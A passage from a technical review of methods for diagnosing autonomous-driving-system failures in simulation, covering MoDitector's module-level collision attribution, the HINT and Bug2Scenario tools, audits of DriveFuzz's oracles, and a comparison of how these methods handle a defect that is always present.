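Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 human-annotated scenarios. They also grouped about 200 distinct failures per driving system into about 12 patterns and inspected representative recordings, which showed unsafe driving by the ego vehicle, such as changing lanes without enough room. The inspection is evidence that the failures the rules accepted were real, but it cannot show how many real failures the rules discarded. The experiments were limited to two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator.

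### Finding the module that made the error

Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings to diagnose the bugs they found, checking sensing, perception, planning and control in turn. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar check for Pylot, an open-source ADS with separate modules, running in CARLA. It compares each module's output with a reference.

- **Perception:** the tool measures how well the box around each detected object overlaps the object's true outline in the simulator. Nearby objects count for more.
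- **Prediction:** it compares each object's predicted path with the path the object actually took. It first shifts the actual path by the perception module's position error, so that this error does not count twice.
- **Planning:** it checks whether the planned path runs into the predicted position of any detected object.
- **Control:** it compares the planned position and speed with the car's actual position and speed one step later.

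MoDitector considers only errors in the last 0.5 seconds before a collision. It attributes the collision to a module if that module's error exceeded its tolerance and no other module's did.

The table shows the average number of collisions attributed to each module in three-hour runs, summed over four driving scenarios. To check the attributions, the researchers reran each scenario and corrected the module's output, starting from its first error in the half-second window. They used the simulator's true data to correct perception and prediction, and immediate braking to correct planning and control.

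| Module | MoDitector | Best other tool | Collisions avoided after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

The reruns are better evidence than the module checks alone, because they show that a different output could prevent the collision. The 100% for planning is surprising because the correction starts so late. Braking at 6 m/s², a car half a second from a stationary obstacle can stop in time only if it is travelling at 6 m/s or less. Many of the collisions probably happened at low speed, or braking may have changed the timing enough for two moving cars to miss each other.

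Requiring a single faulty module leaves many collisions unexplained. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues could not attribute 47 of 98 collisions from AV-Fuzzer to one module, or 190 of 265 from another tool, BehAVExplor. Two modules contributed to a bug that DriveFuzz found in Autoware. The perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the ego vehicle, and the planner also ignored the vehicle's size, so the bumper hit the obstacle during a turn.

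An error in one module does not prove that the module caused the collision either. When the researchers added errors of up to 0.1 metres to the predicted paths in runs that had gone well, only about 1% of the runs failed. With errors of up to 0.5 metres, 17% failed. MoDitector's tolerance for prediction is 0.1, so it can flag errors that would rarely cause a crash by themselves.

The method needs every module's output at each time step, along with the true positions of all objects from the simulator. It does not need the source code, but it cannot test an end-to-end system that has no separate modules.

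*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) explains that faults are hard to locate because small errors in early modules show up later in the chain. Zheng, Li and colleagues address this with HINT in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). HINT uses language models to separate the original error from its later effects, then searches the code. Its top-five accuracy on real Apollo bugs was 77.8%. It requires source code and design documents, and it assumes every run it receives is a failure, so an engineer must filter out unavoidable collisions first.

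### The same symptom from a different cause

Cao and colleagues examined how reliable DriveFuzz's oracles are in ordinary use. Of 1,000 runs with Autoware, 169 triggered at least one oracle. In a manual audit of those 169, they found 13 (7.7%) whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's record and marked 19 (11.2%) as uncertain. Both rates are higher than one would expect from the four misses in 500 provoked cases.

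The audit provides little evidence about collisions. Only 23 of the 169 cases had a collision label, while 150 had a red-light label, and the paper does not break down the errors by type. The audit also covered only runs that triggered an oracle, so the number of violations missed in the other 831 runs is unknown.

Even a correct label describes only the symptom, which Cao and colleagues distinguish from the mechanism, the interaction that led to the failure. For each failure, their tool Bug2Scenario records the road users and objects involved, how they interacted, the symptom, and the conditions that a new test must preserve. In one case, the ego vehicle collided with another road user in its path. A language model given only a scenario summary and the failure label produced a variant in which the ego vehicle ran a red light instead. A new test guided by the recorded mechanism reproduced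 the original kind of collision.

Of 180 variants generated with this guidance, 94 triggered an oracle. Reviewers judged that 65 of the 180 clearly preserved the original mechanism and that another 34 preserved it partly or were borderline. Counting every alarm as a reproduction of the original bug would have included at least 29 variants that did not clearly preserve the mechanism.

Under the similarity relation, two collisions with different causes also count as a match, so a tester should compare the recordings before dismissing the source collision.

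### Catching a defect that is always present

A consistent defect causes a collision in every similar scenario, so comparing those scenarios does not reveal it. The table applies the methods in this section to three earlier examples. Its verdicts follow from the published rules and formulas, not from experiments.

| Method | Case D: obstacle never detected, 40 m | Slow system: obstacle at 35 m | Case A: unavoidable, 12 m |
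|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan fault rules | Correctly confirmed | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed |
| Dynasto's three rules | Correctly confirmed | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed |
| MoDitector | May find no faulty module | May identify the wrong module | May wrongly identify planning |
| Manual review of the mechanism | Can find the missed detection | Can find the late reaction | Can show that the car braked promptly |

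The nuPlan rules catch Case D only because they count every collision with a stationary object as the ego vehicle's fault. Dynasto's rules give the same results because the obstacle never cuts in, brakes or accelerates. Dynasto designed its rules for two moving cars, where they can catch a system that consistently ignores a vehicle cutting in at a safe distance.

MoDitector's published perception formula averages over detected objects, so the undetected obstacle in Case D does not affect the result, even though the simulator has the obstacle's position. The planning and control checks find no error either, because the planned path avoids every object the system has detected and the car follows that path.

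Counting every real object within range, and assigning zero overlap to any that the system misses, would help, but the average could still hide a missed object. If the system detects three nearby cars perfectly, each with a weight of 0.9, and misses a fourth object, the perception error is 1 − 2.7/4 = 0.325, below the tolerance of 0.5. Using the largest error for any single object, as MoDitector already does for prediction, would avoid this.

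The slow system starts braking 1.5 seconds after the obstacle appears and hits it about 1.1 seconds later. If perception caused the delay, that module may be working correctly again by the last half second before the collision, when the planner no longer has a safe path to choose. MoDitector could then wrongly attribute the collision to planning. A longer window would include the original error, but also more unrelated ones.

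DriveFuzz found a real defect similar to Case D. Autoware's combination of lidar and camera data missed objects less than about 50 centimetres high, so moving such an object half a metre along the road would probably not have made Autoware detect it. The collision oracle reported the crashes, and Kim and colleagues traced them to the missed objects by examining the recordings by hand.
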